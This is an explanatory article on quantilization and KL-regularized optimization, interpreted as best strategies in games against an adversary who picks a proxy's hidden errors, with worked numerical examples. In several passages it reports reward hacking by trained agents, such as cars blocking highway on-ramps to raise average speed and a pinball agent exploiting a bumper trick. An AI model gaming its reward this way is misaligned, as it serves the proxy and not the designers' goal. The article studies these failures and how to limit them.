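# Minimax interpretations of quantilization and KL-regularized optimization

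## Background: proxy utilities, base distributions and worst-case choice

Quantilization and KL-regularized optimization are two rules for choosing actions when an agent's score only approximates what its designers want. Both start from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what people usually do in the same situation, and let the agent shift from it towards higher scores, but only by a limited amount. Both are forms of mild optimization, meaning that they stop short of the highest-scoring action by design. Each is also the best strategy in a game against an imagined adversary who decides where the score is wrong. This minimax interpretation connects a common technique for training chatbots with an older theory from statistics and economics about how to choose when the probabilities are unknown.

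### Goodhart's law

The proxy utility U is the score that the agent optimizes. The hidden cost c of an action is the amount by which the proxy overstates the action's true utility, so c = U − true utility. The designers do not know c. If they did, they could subtract it from U and have the agent optimize true utility.

The proxy's error c is harmless if it is the same for every action, because the proxy then ranks actions exactly as the true utility does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about the rewards used with language models. If c varies from action to action, an action can rank highest either because it is good or because the error raises its score, and a wider search finds more candidates whose score is mostly error. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes this problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large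 Models* (2026) gives its usual wording as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes how David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. In the regressional variant, choosing high scores picks out lucky errors. In the extremal variant, the highest scores lie in circumstances unlike any in which people checked the proxy, and the old relation between score and goal fails there.

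*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a severe example of proxy failure in a traffic simulator, where a few autonomous cars share the road with a larger number of human drivers. The goal is short commutes, so the true reward (the word for utility in reinforcement learning) is minus the total commute time. The proxy is average speed, which is sensible because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when the autonomous cars drive roughly as people do. Cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the highway on-ramps. This raised the average because traffic already on the highway flowed freely, but vehicles on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2.28 thousand under human-like driving to −57.38 thousand. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so ordinary driving provides almost no evidence that the proxy fails there.

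Even a strong correlation between proxy and true utility under ordinary behaviour gives little protection when the proxy is maximized. In a toy example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model has three possible outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Under these probabilities, the correlation between score and acceptability works out at about 0.88, and the average acceptability at about 0.74. But the rare third output has the highest score, so a maximizer always produces it and gets an acceptability of 0.4.

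Optimizing a proxy is not always harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results showing that the effect depends largely on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often very large values occur. Pushing the proxy higher keeps helping if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, but it can become useless or harmful if the errors have the heavier tail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, under mild conditions, a modest amount of information is enough for some proxy to let a sufficiently limited agent improve on current performance. An agent might therefore do better by using a proxy without pushing it to the limit.

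### The base distribution and two mild rules

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy with some range of behaviour in mind, and that the proxy tracks the goal within that range. The base distribution γ makes the range explicit by assigning a probability to each action. It might describe what a human would do or what a language model does before further training. The agent picks its own distribution p over the same actions. The density ratio p(a)/γ(a) is how many times more probable action a is under p than under γ.

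One mild rule ranks the actions by proxy utility, keeps the best-scoring part that holds a fraction q of γ's probability, and draws an action at random from that part in proportion to γ. With q = 0.1, this is roughly the same as drawing a thousand actions from γ, keeping the hundred highest-scoring ones and choosing one of those at random. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called an agent that does this a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, likens such an agent to a compromise between a human and a maximizer when γ describes human actions. Setting q = 1 gives back the base distribution, and shrinking q towards zero approaches the maximizer. Quantilizers are attractive because their expected harm is bounded. With q = 0.1, it is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

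MIRI presents quantilization as a precise form of satisficing, the older idea of settling for any action that is good enough. A plain satisficer could build a maximizer and hand it the decision, because that may also be good enough. A quantilizer will rarely do this if the base distribution γ gives such delegation very little probability, so γ both provides the protection and limits how safe the rule can be.

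The other mild rule sets no cut-off. It lets the agent choose any p it likes but subtracts a charge for moving away from γ, so that the agent maximizes

average of U under p − β × KL(p‖γ).

Here KL(p‖γ) measures how far p has moved from the base distribution γ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A very large β keeps p very close to γ, while a β near zero leaves the agent almost free to maximize the proxy utility.

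### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(p‖γ) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a)/γ(a) ), summed over all actions a.

Suppose there are only two actions, and the base distribution takes the ordinary one with probability 0.9 and the unusual one with probability 0.1. An agent that takes each half of the time has a divergence of

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

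The ordinary action contributes a negative amount because the agent takes it less often than the base distribution does, but the total is never negative and is zero only when p and γ are the same. If the unusual action has a proxy utility of 1 and the ordinary one 0, the shift raises the average score from 0.1 to 0.5. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.51, which exceeds the gain of 0.4, so the shift is worse than keeping the base distribution. At β = 0.5 the penalty is about 0.26, so the shift is worth making.

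The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them and averaging under γ gives 0.37 instead. The logarithm matters more, because it makes the divergence grow slowly as an action becomes rarer. An agent that always takes the unusual action has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. If the base distribution took that action only once in a thousand times, the divergence would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which is only three times as large for an action a hundred times rarer. If an action's base probability is exactly zero, giving it any positive probability makes the divergence infinite, so the agent never takes it.

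### The penalty in language-model training

The KL rule is familiar from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to give the preferred answer the higher score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. The learned score is a proxy utility, and training can amplify small faults in it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such fault. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers that did not. Mentions of these creatures then became more common from one model to the next, including in answers where users had not selected that personality.

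To limit this, developers commonly maximize the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which applies a penalty to each token, the small unit of text in which a language model writes. The penalty is β times the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to the token. The reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that the divergence is averaged over answers written by the trained model, which matches the order KL(p‖γ) above. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this penalizes the trained model for raising the probability of outputs to which the reference model assigned low probability.

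Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effect using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model had a true reward of 16.37. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The 16.81 is for the best of several penalty strengths, which a developer without access to the true reward would have found harder to identify.

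Researchers disagree about whether the penalty in the textbook objective is needed. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) describes the penalty as both preserving what the reference model knows and discouraging the exploitation of reward errors. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent works that got better results without it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) acknowledges that a fixed reference can hold learning back but argues that dropping the penalty is often unwise, because models trained without any constraint tend to drift into incoherent text. Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the rewards. There is little to guard against when a program can check an answer exactly, as in much mathematical training, because the hidden cost is close to zero. The same can't be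 assumed of a reward learned from human judgments.

### Ellsberg's urn and maxmin expected utility

To guard against unknown errors, we need to say what "unknown" means. In Leonard Savage's theory, the standard one in the 1950s, a rational person acts as if every event had a definite probability. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which many reasonable people don't act this way. In one example, there are two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, while urn B holds black and red balls in an undisclosed proportion. A correct bet on the colour of one drawn ball pays $100. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

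No single probability for urn B fits these preferences. Preferring urn A for bets on black and also for bets on red implies that each color has a chance below one half in urn B, but the two chances must add up to one. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggested that a person facing urn B has too little information to form one probability distribution and so considers a set of them. The person calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. This rule is called maxmin expected utility. Counting utility in dollars, a bet on urn A is worth $50. If urn B could hold anything from 0 to 100 black balls, a bet on either colour is worth $0. If the person knows that it holds between 40 and 60 balls of each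 colour, either bet is worth $40.

The theorem in that working paper, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published as a journal article in 1989, derives the rule from conditions on preferences. Most are standard, such as completeness and transitivity, but two are distinctive. Certainty-independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when the person mixes both, in the same proportion, with an option whose payoff does not depend on the unknown state. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. Someone who meets all the conditions chooses as if ranking options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions.

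The urn example shows why randomizing can help. Suppose you toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on red if it lands tails. Your chance of winning is one half whatever urn B contains, so the mixed bet is worth $50, more than either pure bet. Randomizing hedges against ambiguity, which is one reason a worst-case rule can favor a distribution over actions even though a single best action is enough to maximize ordinary expected utility.

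The theorem shows which attitudes amount to worst-case choice, but not that a sensible person must have them. Ellsberg considered the minority who preferred the unknown urn no less reasonable than the majority, and the decision rule he proposed in 1961 weighed a best estimate as well as the worst case.

### The game against an adversary

Worst-case choice is also a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Suppose an opponent fills urn B to keep the bettor's expected winnings low, knowing how the bettor chooses but not how the coin will land. A bettor who always names black faces an urn full of red balls and wins nothing. A bettor who tosses the coin wins $50 on average, whatever the opponent does. The opponent can hold any bettor to that average by putting in 50 balls of each colour. The value of a game is the average amount that one player can guarantee and the other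 can prevent them from exceeding, which here is $50. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a value, provided both players may randomize.

For an agent with a flawed proxy, the hidden cost plays the role of the unknown urn. The agent chooses p, the adversary chooses a cost function c, and the agent receives the average of U − c under p. An adversary with no limits could assign a ruinous cost to every action, making all choices equally bad. The game is informative only when the adversary must choose from a restricted set of costs, called the ambiguity set, or is penalized for extreme choices, as in the multiplier preferences of the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent. The agent's best choice depends heavily on the restriction or penalty used.

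### Four actions and a question

Suppose an agent has four actions open to it, with these base probabilities and proxy utilities:

| Action | Base probability γ | Proxy utility U |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routine | 0.50 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.30 | 1 |
| Clever | 0.19 | 2 |
| Bizarre | 0.01 | 5 |

The base distribution scores 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.73 on average. The table omits the hidden costs because the agent does not know them.

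A quantilizer and a KL-penalized agent each choose among these actions exactly as an agent would if it were guarding against the worst that a particular kind of adversary could do. This could be a reason to be mild, if the adversary's options resemble the ways real proxies fail. It could also be little more than a restatement of the rule, since a theorist who is free to design the adversary can make many different rules look prudent.

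## The quantilizer theorem and the game behind it

A quantilizer's expected harm is limited because it never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Jessica Taylor proved that if designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative, capping every action's density ratio is the only way to get such a limit, and that quantilizing gives the highest average proxy utility the cap allows. Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, also described quantilizing as the best strategy in a game against an adversary who chooses the cost.

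### The exact definition

E_p[U] is the average of U under the agent's distribution p, and E_γ[U] is its average under the base distribution γ. If an action's consequences are uncertain, U(a) is the action's expected proxy utility.

To build a q-quantilizer, rank the actions by proxy utility and go down the ranking until the actions passed so far hold at least a fraction q of γ's probability. Let m be the proxy utility at which this happens, and let G be the total base probability of the actions that score above m. The quantilizer then chooses as follows:

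- An action with U(a) > m gets probability γ(a)/q.
- An action with U(a) < m gets probability zero.
- The actions with U(a) = m share the remaining probability, 1 − G/q, in proportion to γ.

The last line covers both ties and a single action that straddles the cut-off. In the four-action example, Bizarre and Clever together hold 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20 of the base probability. A 0.2-quantilizer takes Bizarre with probability 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 and Clever with probability 0.95, so its average proxy utility is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.15. At q = 0.3 the cut-off falls inside Careful. Bizarre gets probability 0.033, Clever gets 0.633, and Careful gets the remaining 0.333, even though its upper limit, γ(a)/q, is 1.

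Definitions differ slightly in how they handle ties. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides probability among tied actions in proportion to the base distribution, as above. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, puts tied actions in an arbitrary order, so that at most one of them gets a partial share. The choice doesn't affect the average proxy utility or the proofs below, because under both definitions p(a) is at most γ(a)/q for every action.

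### The bound on cost

Suppose the hidden cost c is never negative, so the proxy may overstate an action's true utility but never understates it. Taylor's first result is that, for every such c,

E_p[c] ≤ (1/q) × E_γ[c].

The expected cost on the left is the sum of p(a)c(a) over all actions. Because p(a) is at most γ(a)/q and c(a) is not negative, each term is at most γ(a)c(a)/q. Adding up these upper bounds gives the base distribution's expected cost divided by q. The bound holds no matter which actions are costly, but it covers only a single choice. If an agent quantilizes repeatedly, the factors of 1/q can multiply.

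The bound can be exact or very loose. If Bizarre has a hidden cost of 10 and the other actions have none, the base distribution's expected cost is 0.1 and the 0.2-quantilizer's is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is five times as much. If Routine is the only costly action, the quantilizer's expected cost is zero because it never takes Routine.

The proof does not use the ranking by proxy utility. An online essay, *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, gives the same argument for any agent that multiplies the base probabilities by non-negative weights and rescales them to add up to one. For such an agent, q is the average weight under γ divided by the largest weight. The bound alone is therefore no reason to quantilize, since an agent that listed actions alphabetically and sampled from the first fifth of γ's probability mass would have the same protection as a 0.2-quantilizer.

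### From the bound to a cap on every action

Now suppose designers want an agent whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost, and they want this to hold for every non-negative cost function. Taylor's second result is that the agent must then satisfy

p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

To see why, suppose the agent breaks this cap on some action a*. Consider a cost function that equals 1/γ(a*) on a* and zero everywhere else. The base distribution's expected cost is γ(a*) × 1/γ(a*) = 1. The agent's expected cost is p(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q because the agent broke the cap, so the bound fails for this cost function. Conversely, the first result shows that any agent within the cap satisfies the bound. Limiting expected cost for every c is therefore equivalent to capping every density ratio.

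An agent that always takes Clever, for example, has a density ratio of 1/0.19, or about 5.26, on that action, which slightly exceeds a factor-of-five bound. The agent violates the bound under a cost function that assigns a positive cost only to Clever.

If an agent takes an action that the base distribution γ never takes, its expected cost can't be bounded, because even an arbitrarily large cost on that action adds nothing to E_γ[c]. Carey points out that this affects many methods that mix imitation with optimization. When actions form a continuum, such as steering angles, each exact action usually has a base probability of zero, so an agent that settles on one has an unbounded worst-case cost. This is true even if the agent chose the action by maximizing the sum of proxy utility and resemblance to human demonstrations. The guarantee requires the agent to spread its choices out roughly as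 γ does, as well as to resemble ordinary behaviour.

The argument depends on allowing every cost function, even one that makes a single steering angle disastrous and the angles on either side harmless. Designers who could rule out such functions might get the same bound from a looser cap.

### The best use of the cap

Taylor's third result is that no distribution within the cap has a higher average proxy utility than the quantilizer. Let Q be the q-quantilizer's distribution and p any other distribution within the cap. The probabilities in each add up to one, so subtracting the cut-off m from every utility leaves the difference between their averages unchanged:

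E_Q[U] − E_p[U] = Σ (Q(a) − p(a)) × (U(a) − m).

None of the terms in this sum can be negative. For an action above the cut-off, U(a) − m is positive and Q(a) is at the cap, so Q(a) − p(a) is at least zero. For an action below the cut-off, U(a) − m is negative and Q(a) is zero, so Q(a) − p(a) is at most zero. In both cases the product is at least zero. Actions exactly at the cut-off contribute nothing, so it doesn't matter how they share their probability. The difference is therefore at least zero, and p's expected utility cannot exceed Q's.

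A quantilizer therefore has the highest expected proxy utility of any agent that stays within the cap. An agent that copies γ also satisfies the factor-of-five bound easily, but its average proxy utility in the example is only 0.73, compared with the quantilizer's 2.15. When MIRI describes quantilization as optimal among low-cost strategies, "low-cost" means within a factor that the designers have already chosen. Whether five is a sensible factor depends on how costly ordinary behaviour is, which the theorem does not specify.

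### The game

Designers who don't have a factor in mind may still have some idea of how wrong the proxy is about ordinary actions. Taylor considered designers who know that the average absolute gap between proxy and true utility under γ is at most k. The agent chooses p, and an adversary then chooses the true utility function that makes the agent's result as bad as possible while keeping the average gap at or below k.

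The adversary has no use for true utilities above the proxy. They would help the agent, and they would use up some of the permitted error. The adversary's choice therefore comes down to a non-negative cost function with E_γ[c] ≤ k, and the agent's problem is to

maximize over p the minimum over c of E_p[U − c].

Carey gives a reason to expect a limit like k when γ comes from human demonstrations. A good teacher's demonstrations should show whatever the explicit goal leaves out. For example, someone teaching a robot to drive may never mention cyclists but steer around them every time. The proxy then has a large error about hitting cyclists but a small average error over the teacher's own driving.

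Real proxies sometimes also understate an action's value. Designers can count understatements as zero when they estimate k, and the guarantee is still a valid lower bound on true utility. They cannot let understatements cancel overstatements in the average, because a cost function that can be negative makes the adversary far more powerful.

To find the adversary's best reply to a given p, write the agent's expected cost as

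E_p[c] = Σ (p(a)/γ(a)) × γ(a)c(a).

The quantities γ(a)c(a) add up to at most k, and the adversary decides how to divide that total among the actions. Each unit assigned to action a costs the agent p(a)/γ(a). The adversary therefore does best by putting everything on an action where the density ratio is largest, which means giving that action a cost of k/γ(a) and all the others a cost of zero. The agent's guaranteed true utility is

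E_p[U] − k × (largest density ratio).

Kosoy wrote this penalty as k × exp(D∞(p‖γ)), where D∞ is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, the logarithm of the largest density ratio. By contrast, a large ratio on an action that the agent rarely takes may barely affect the KL divergence. For example, an agent that follows γ 95% of the time and takes Bizarre the other 5% has a KL divergence from γ of only about 0.06. But it takes Bizarre nearly six times as often as γ does, and the adversary can exploit that.

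The best strategy is a quantilizer. For any p with largest density ratio 1/q, the q-quantilizer has a ratio no larger than 1/q and, by Taylor's third result, at least as much average proxy utility as p. Its guarantee is therefore at least as good, so the agent only has to find the q that maximizes E_Q[U] − k/q.

With k = 0.1, the four-action example gives these guarantees:

| Strategy | Average proxy utility | Largest density ratio | Guaranteed true utility |
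|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base distribution | 0.73 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 1.46 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 2.15 | 5 | 1.65 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.30 | 10 | 1.30 |
| Always Clever | 2.00 | 5.26 | 1.47 |
| Always Bizarre | 5.00 | 100 | −5.00 |

The 0.2-quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy, including those not in the table. It beats always taking Clever because a small chance of Bizarre raises the average proxy utility and slightly lowers the probability of Clever. Always taking Bizarre is by far the worst, since the adversary can give Bizarre a cost of 10 without the average cost under γ exceeding 0.1.

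This result depends on how the designers describe the proxy's errors. *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* considers an agent that has a probability distribution over the utility of each action and a bound on how badly that distribution predicts true utility on average under γ. The best strategy is then often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also leaves out the highest-scoring actions because their estimates are too noisy. Under Taylor's bound on average error, the agent never has a reason to leave those actions out.

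### Which actions the agent keeps

At the best cut-off, the agent keeps every action whose proxy utility is higher than the guaranteed value of choosing randomly among the actions it keeps.

Suppose the agent samples from γ restricted to some set S of top-scoring actions, whose total base probability is γ(S). Every action in S then has a density ratio of 1/γ(S), so the guarantee is

V = (Σ γ(a)U(a) − k) / γ(S), summing over the actions in S.

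If the agent adds another action b, both γ(b)U(b) and γ(b) enter this fraction, one above the line and one below. The new guarantee is

(γ(S) × V + γ(b) × U(b)) / (γ(S) + γ(b)),

which is a weighted average of the old guarantee V and the new action's proxy utility U(b). Adding b therefore raises the guarantee when U(b) is above V and lowers it when U(b) is below V.

In the example, a lottery containing only Bizarre has a guarantee of −5. Clever has a proxy utility of 2, so adding it raises the guarantee to (0.01 × −5 + 0.19 × 2)/0.20 = 1.65. Careful has a proxy utility of 1, which is less than 1.65, so the agent stops at Clever because adding Careful would lower the guarantee to 1.26.

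The agent takes Clever 95% of the time, even though Clever's proxy utility of 2 is below the lottery's average of 2.15, because including Clever lowers the largest density ratio from 100 to 5. This is the same hedging that made the coin toss worthwhile in Ellsberg's urn example. Clever has a lower proxy utility than Bizarre, but the agent needs it to avoid concentrating on an action about which the proxy could be badly wrong.

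The adversary can also hold every agent to at most 1.65 by assigning each kept action a cost equal to the amount by which its proxy utility exceeds V. This cost is 3.35 for Bizarre and 0.35 for Clever, and the average under γ is 0.01 × 3.35 + 0.19 × 0.35 = 0.1, which equals k. Both actions are then truly worth 1.65, while Careful and Routine are worth 1 and 0, so even an agent that knew these costs could do no better than 1.65. The quantilizer guarantees that amount, so 1.65 is the value of the game. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

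### Fixing the factor or fixing the error

In Taylor's theorem, designers fix the factor 1/q, and the agent collects as much proxy utility as it can within that limit. In the game, designers instead supply k, from which the best factor is calculated.

Kosoy described the two forms as almost equivalent. Both produce lotteries in which neither proxy utility nor worst-case cost can be improved without worsening the other. A lottery that is optimal in the game also solves the constrained problem when the factor is set to the lottery's largest density ratio. Conversely, a quantilizer with a fixed q is optimal in the game for some value of k, though possibly only one. In the example, the 0.1-quantilizer is optimal only when k is exactly 0.03, where it ties with the 0.2-quantilizer.

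The guarantees also differ. A fixed q limits the agent's expected cost to a multiple of the base distribution's, even if designers don't know k. The game gives a definite lower bound on true utility, but the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of k. Suppose designers estimate k at 0.1, but the mean hidden cost under γ is 0.5. The factor-of-five limit still holds, but it now permits an expected cost of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 0.2-quantilizer's worst case is 2.15 − 2.5 = −0.35. Following the base distribution would have given 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23.

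### The option of doing nothing

In Taylor's version of the game, the agent can also decline to act, which gives a true utility of zero. If it acts with probability α, its guaranteed expected utility is α times the guarantee of the lottery it would use. The best α is therefore 1 when that guarantee is positive and 0 when it is negative, so the agent either quantilizes or does nothing.

At k = 0.1 the agent in the example acts, because it can guarantee 1.65. At k = 1 even the base distribution guarantees only 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, and any smaller q lowers the guarantee, so the agent does nothing. The agent switches between acting and doing nothing at k = 0.73. An agent with a fixed q and no option to do nothing keeps acting however poor the proxy is.

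This safeguard depends on where designers place zero on the utility scale. Adding 10 to every action's proxy utility, which usually changes no decision, could make this agent act when it should have stayed idle, so designers have to measure utility relative to inaction. They also have to know that inaction is harmless, which may be reasonable for a program that gives advice but is much less so for one already flying a plane.

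### Exact and approximate quantilizers

The proofs apply to an agent that samples exactly from the top fraction of γ. Carey tested neural networks that learned to do this approximately from 380 recordings of people playing video pinball. The proxy was the score shown in the game. The true score subtracted a penalty for the share of time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where a player can keep it bouncing indefinitely. This penalty is never negative, so Taylor's guarantee would cover an exact quantilizer.

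A reinforcement learner trained on the displayed score exploited the trick and got a low true score. The quantilizers did better, but somewhat worse than a network that imitated all the recorded games. Carey notes that the networks had only a sample from the base distribution and could only approximate its top fraction. At q = 0.1, the top fraction of the sample is about 38 games. The displayed score showed no clear upward trend as q fell, so the quantilizers were probably not reproducing what made the best games good. If lowering q doesn't raise proxy utility, it only increases the possible cost, k/q.

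## The KL penalty as an adversary who changes the rewards

A KL-regularized agent also plays optimally in a game where an adversary picks the hidden costs. The adversary's budget lets it assign positive costs to some actions only if it assigns negative costs to others. A short calculation gives both the agent's optimal distribution and this budget.

### The agent's best distribution

The agent wants the p that maximizes E_p[U] − β KL(p‖γ). To find it, multiply each action's base probability by exp(U(a)/β), which gives high-scoring actions more weight, and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

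p*(a) = γ(a) exp(U(a)/β) / Z, where Z = E_γ[exp(U/β)].

Taking logarithms turns this definition into U(a) = β ln(p*(a)/γ(a)) + β ln Z. If we substitute that for U in the agent's objective and collect the logarithms, we get

E_p[U] − β KL(p‖γ) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*).

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The second subtracts a divergence that is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise. So p* is the only best choice, and the highest value of the objective is

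V = β ln E_γ[exp(U/β)].

In the four-action example with β = 1, the weights before rescaling are 0.50, 0.82, 1.40 and 1.48, which add up to 4.20. The agent therefore takes Routine with probability 0.119, Careful with 0.194, Clever with 0.334 and Bizarre with 0.353. Its average proxy utility is 2.63, the penalty is 1.19, and V = ln 4.20 = 1.44. The probability of Bizarre rises from 0.01 to 0.353 because its proxy utility of 5 multiplies its weight by about 148.

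V falls towards γ's average of 0.73 as β grows, and rises towards 5 as β shrinks towards zero.

### From a penalty to a set of costs

We can find the adversary using the convex conjugate. Suppose f(p) is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the agent's distribution p. Its conjugate maps the costs c to the largest value of E_p[c] − f(p) over all p. For a curve on paper, the conjugate records where the tangent line of each slope meets the vertical axis. The tangent lines determine the curve, so taking the conjugate twice gives back the original function.

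Let f be the penalty β KL(p‖γ). Its conjugate needs no new work, because finding it means solving the agent's own problem with c in place of U. The answer is β ln E_γ[exp(c/β)], and taking the conjugate again recovers the penalty:

β KL(p‖γ) = the maximum over c of { E_p[c] − β ln E_γ[exp(c/β)] }.

Adding the same constant to every cost raises both terms in the braces equally, so the difference stays the same. We can therefore shift any cost function until E_γ[exp(c/β)] = 1 and the second term vanishes. Letting the adversary go below 1 changes nothing, since it could then raise every cost a little and do more damage. This gives

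β KL(p‖γ) = the largest E_p[c] over all costs with E_γ[exp(c/β)] ≤ 1.

The penalty is thus the most that an adversary with this budget can take from an agent that plays p. KL-regularized choice becomes a max-min problem:

maximize over p the minimum over c of E_p[U − c], subject to E_γ[exp(c/β)] ≤ 1.

The true utility is U − c, so the agent's penalized score is a lower bound on its average true utility for every hidden cost c within the budget.

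### What the budget allows

Each action uses γ(a) × exp(c(a)/β) of a total budget of 1. If the proxy is exactly right, every cost is zero and each action uses γ(a). These amounts add up to 1, so the adversary has no budget left. To give one action a positive cost, it has to give another a negative cost, which makes the other action's true utility higher than its proxy utility.

The adversary can lower the reward of a rare action a lot while raising the others only slightly. At β = 1, lowering Bizarre by 3 uses 0.01 × exp(3), or about 0.20, of the constraint's limit of 1, and the adversary can offset this by raising the other three actions by 0.21 each. Lowering Routine by only 0.5 uses 0.82, and the other actions must each rise by 1.05. The reduction for any action a must also stay below β ln(1/γ(a)), which is 0.69 for Routine and 4.61 for Bizarre, and the adversary can approach this limit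 only by raising the other actions enormously. The quantilizer's adversary, by contrast, could penalize a single action heavily without raising any other.

Jensen's inequality shows what the budget implies for costs on average. It states that the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so

exp(E_γ[c]/β) ≤ E_γ[exp(c/β)] ≤ 1,

and hence E_γ[c] ≤ 0. The game therefore assumes that the proxy does not overstate the value of ordinary behaviour on average. That is a strong assumption, but designers can relax it without changing what the agent does. If they raise the budget from 1 to exp(b/β), the adversary can add b to every cost. The best p stays the same, and the guaranteed utility drops by b.

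### The worst-case costs

Against a given p, the adversary's best reply is

c(a) = β ln(p(a)/γ(a)).

These costs use the whole budget because exp(c(a)/β) equals the density ratio p(a)/γ(a), which averages to 1 under γ. Their average under p is β KL(p‖γ), the most the adversary can subtract from the agent's expected reward. So the adversary lowers the rewards of actions that are more likely under p than under γ and raises the rewards of those that are less likely.

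If the agent plays p*, the formula reduces to c(a) = U(a) − V. At β = 1 the example comes out as follows:

| Action | Base probability γ | Agent's probability p* | Proxy utility U | Worst-case cost c | True utility U − c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 0.50 | 0.119 | 0 | −1.44 | 1.44 |
| Careful | 0.30 | 0.194 | 1 | −0.44 | 1.44 |
| Clever | 0.19 | 0.334 | 2 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| Bizarre | 0.01 | 0.353 | 5 | 3.56 | 1.44 |

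*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) proves that, at the solution of the game, every action is worth the same after the adversary's changes. The adversary may choose any costs c but incurs an exponential penalty, E_γ[exp(c/β)]. This penalty shifts all the costs by a constant, which is zero at β = 1, and leaves the agent's distribution unchanged.

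The agent is indifferent between actions because no action can stay worse than the rest. Suppose one action were worth less than the others after the adversary reduced the rewards. The agent would stop taking it. The adversary would then lose nothing by shrinking the reduction on that action, and could use the freed budget to reduce the rewards of actions the agent does take. It would keep shrinking the reduction until the action was worth taking again.

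Although every action nets 1.44, the agent has to mix them as p* does because the adversary would answer any other mixture with different costs. An agent that always took Bizarre would face a cost of up to 4.61 and could count on only 0.39. Always taking Clever guarantees 0.34, and copying γ guarantees 0.73. The adversary can hold every agent to 1.44 by using the costs in the table. The two strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and 1.44 is the value of the game.

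In language-model training, the KL penalties on an answer's tokens add up to β ln(p/γ) for the whole answer, which is the worst-case cost. The model therefore already receives the proxy reward minus the cost this adversary would choose.

### Robust sets

In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) used the budget to derive a guarantee about changed rewards. They define the robust set as all the rewards that the adversary could produce. Under any reward in this set, the agent's average reward is at least as high as its penalized score under the original reward. This holds without retraining the agent, even if its distribution is not optimal.

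For example, suppose Bizarre has a proxy utility of 5 but a true utility of 2, while every other action's true utility is 0.21 higher than its proxy utility. These errors are just within the budget at β = 1. The agent's average true utility is then 1.71, which is above the guaranteed 1.44.

Brekelmans and colleagues plotted the robust set for two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, showing every pair of changed rewards that the constraint permits. With a strong penalty (β = 10), the edge of the set is almost a straight line, whose slope depends on the ratio of the two base probabilities. This is because exp(c/β) is close to 1 + c/β when β is large, so the constraint is nearly E_γ[c] ≤ 0 and the adversary can lower one reward in exchange for raising the other at a fixed rate. With a weak penalty, the edge bends towards a right angle, because when β is close to zero, even a small reduction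 in reward makes exp(c/β) huge, so the adversary can hardly lower either reward.

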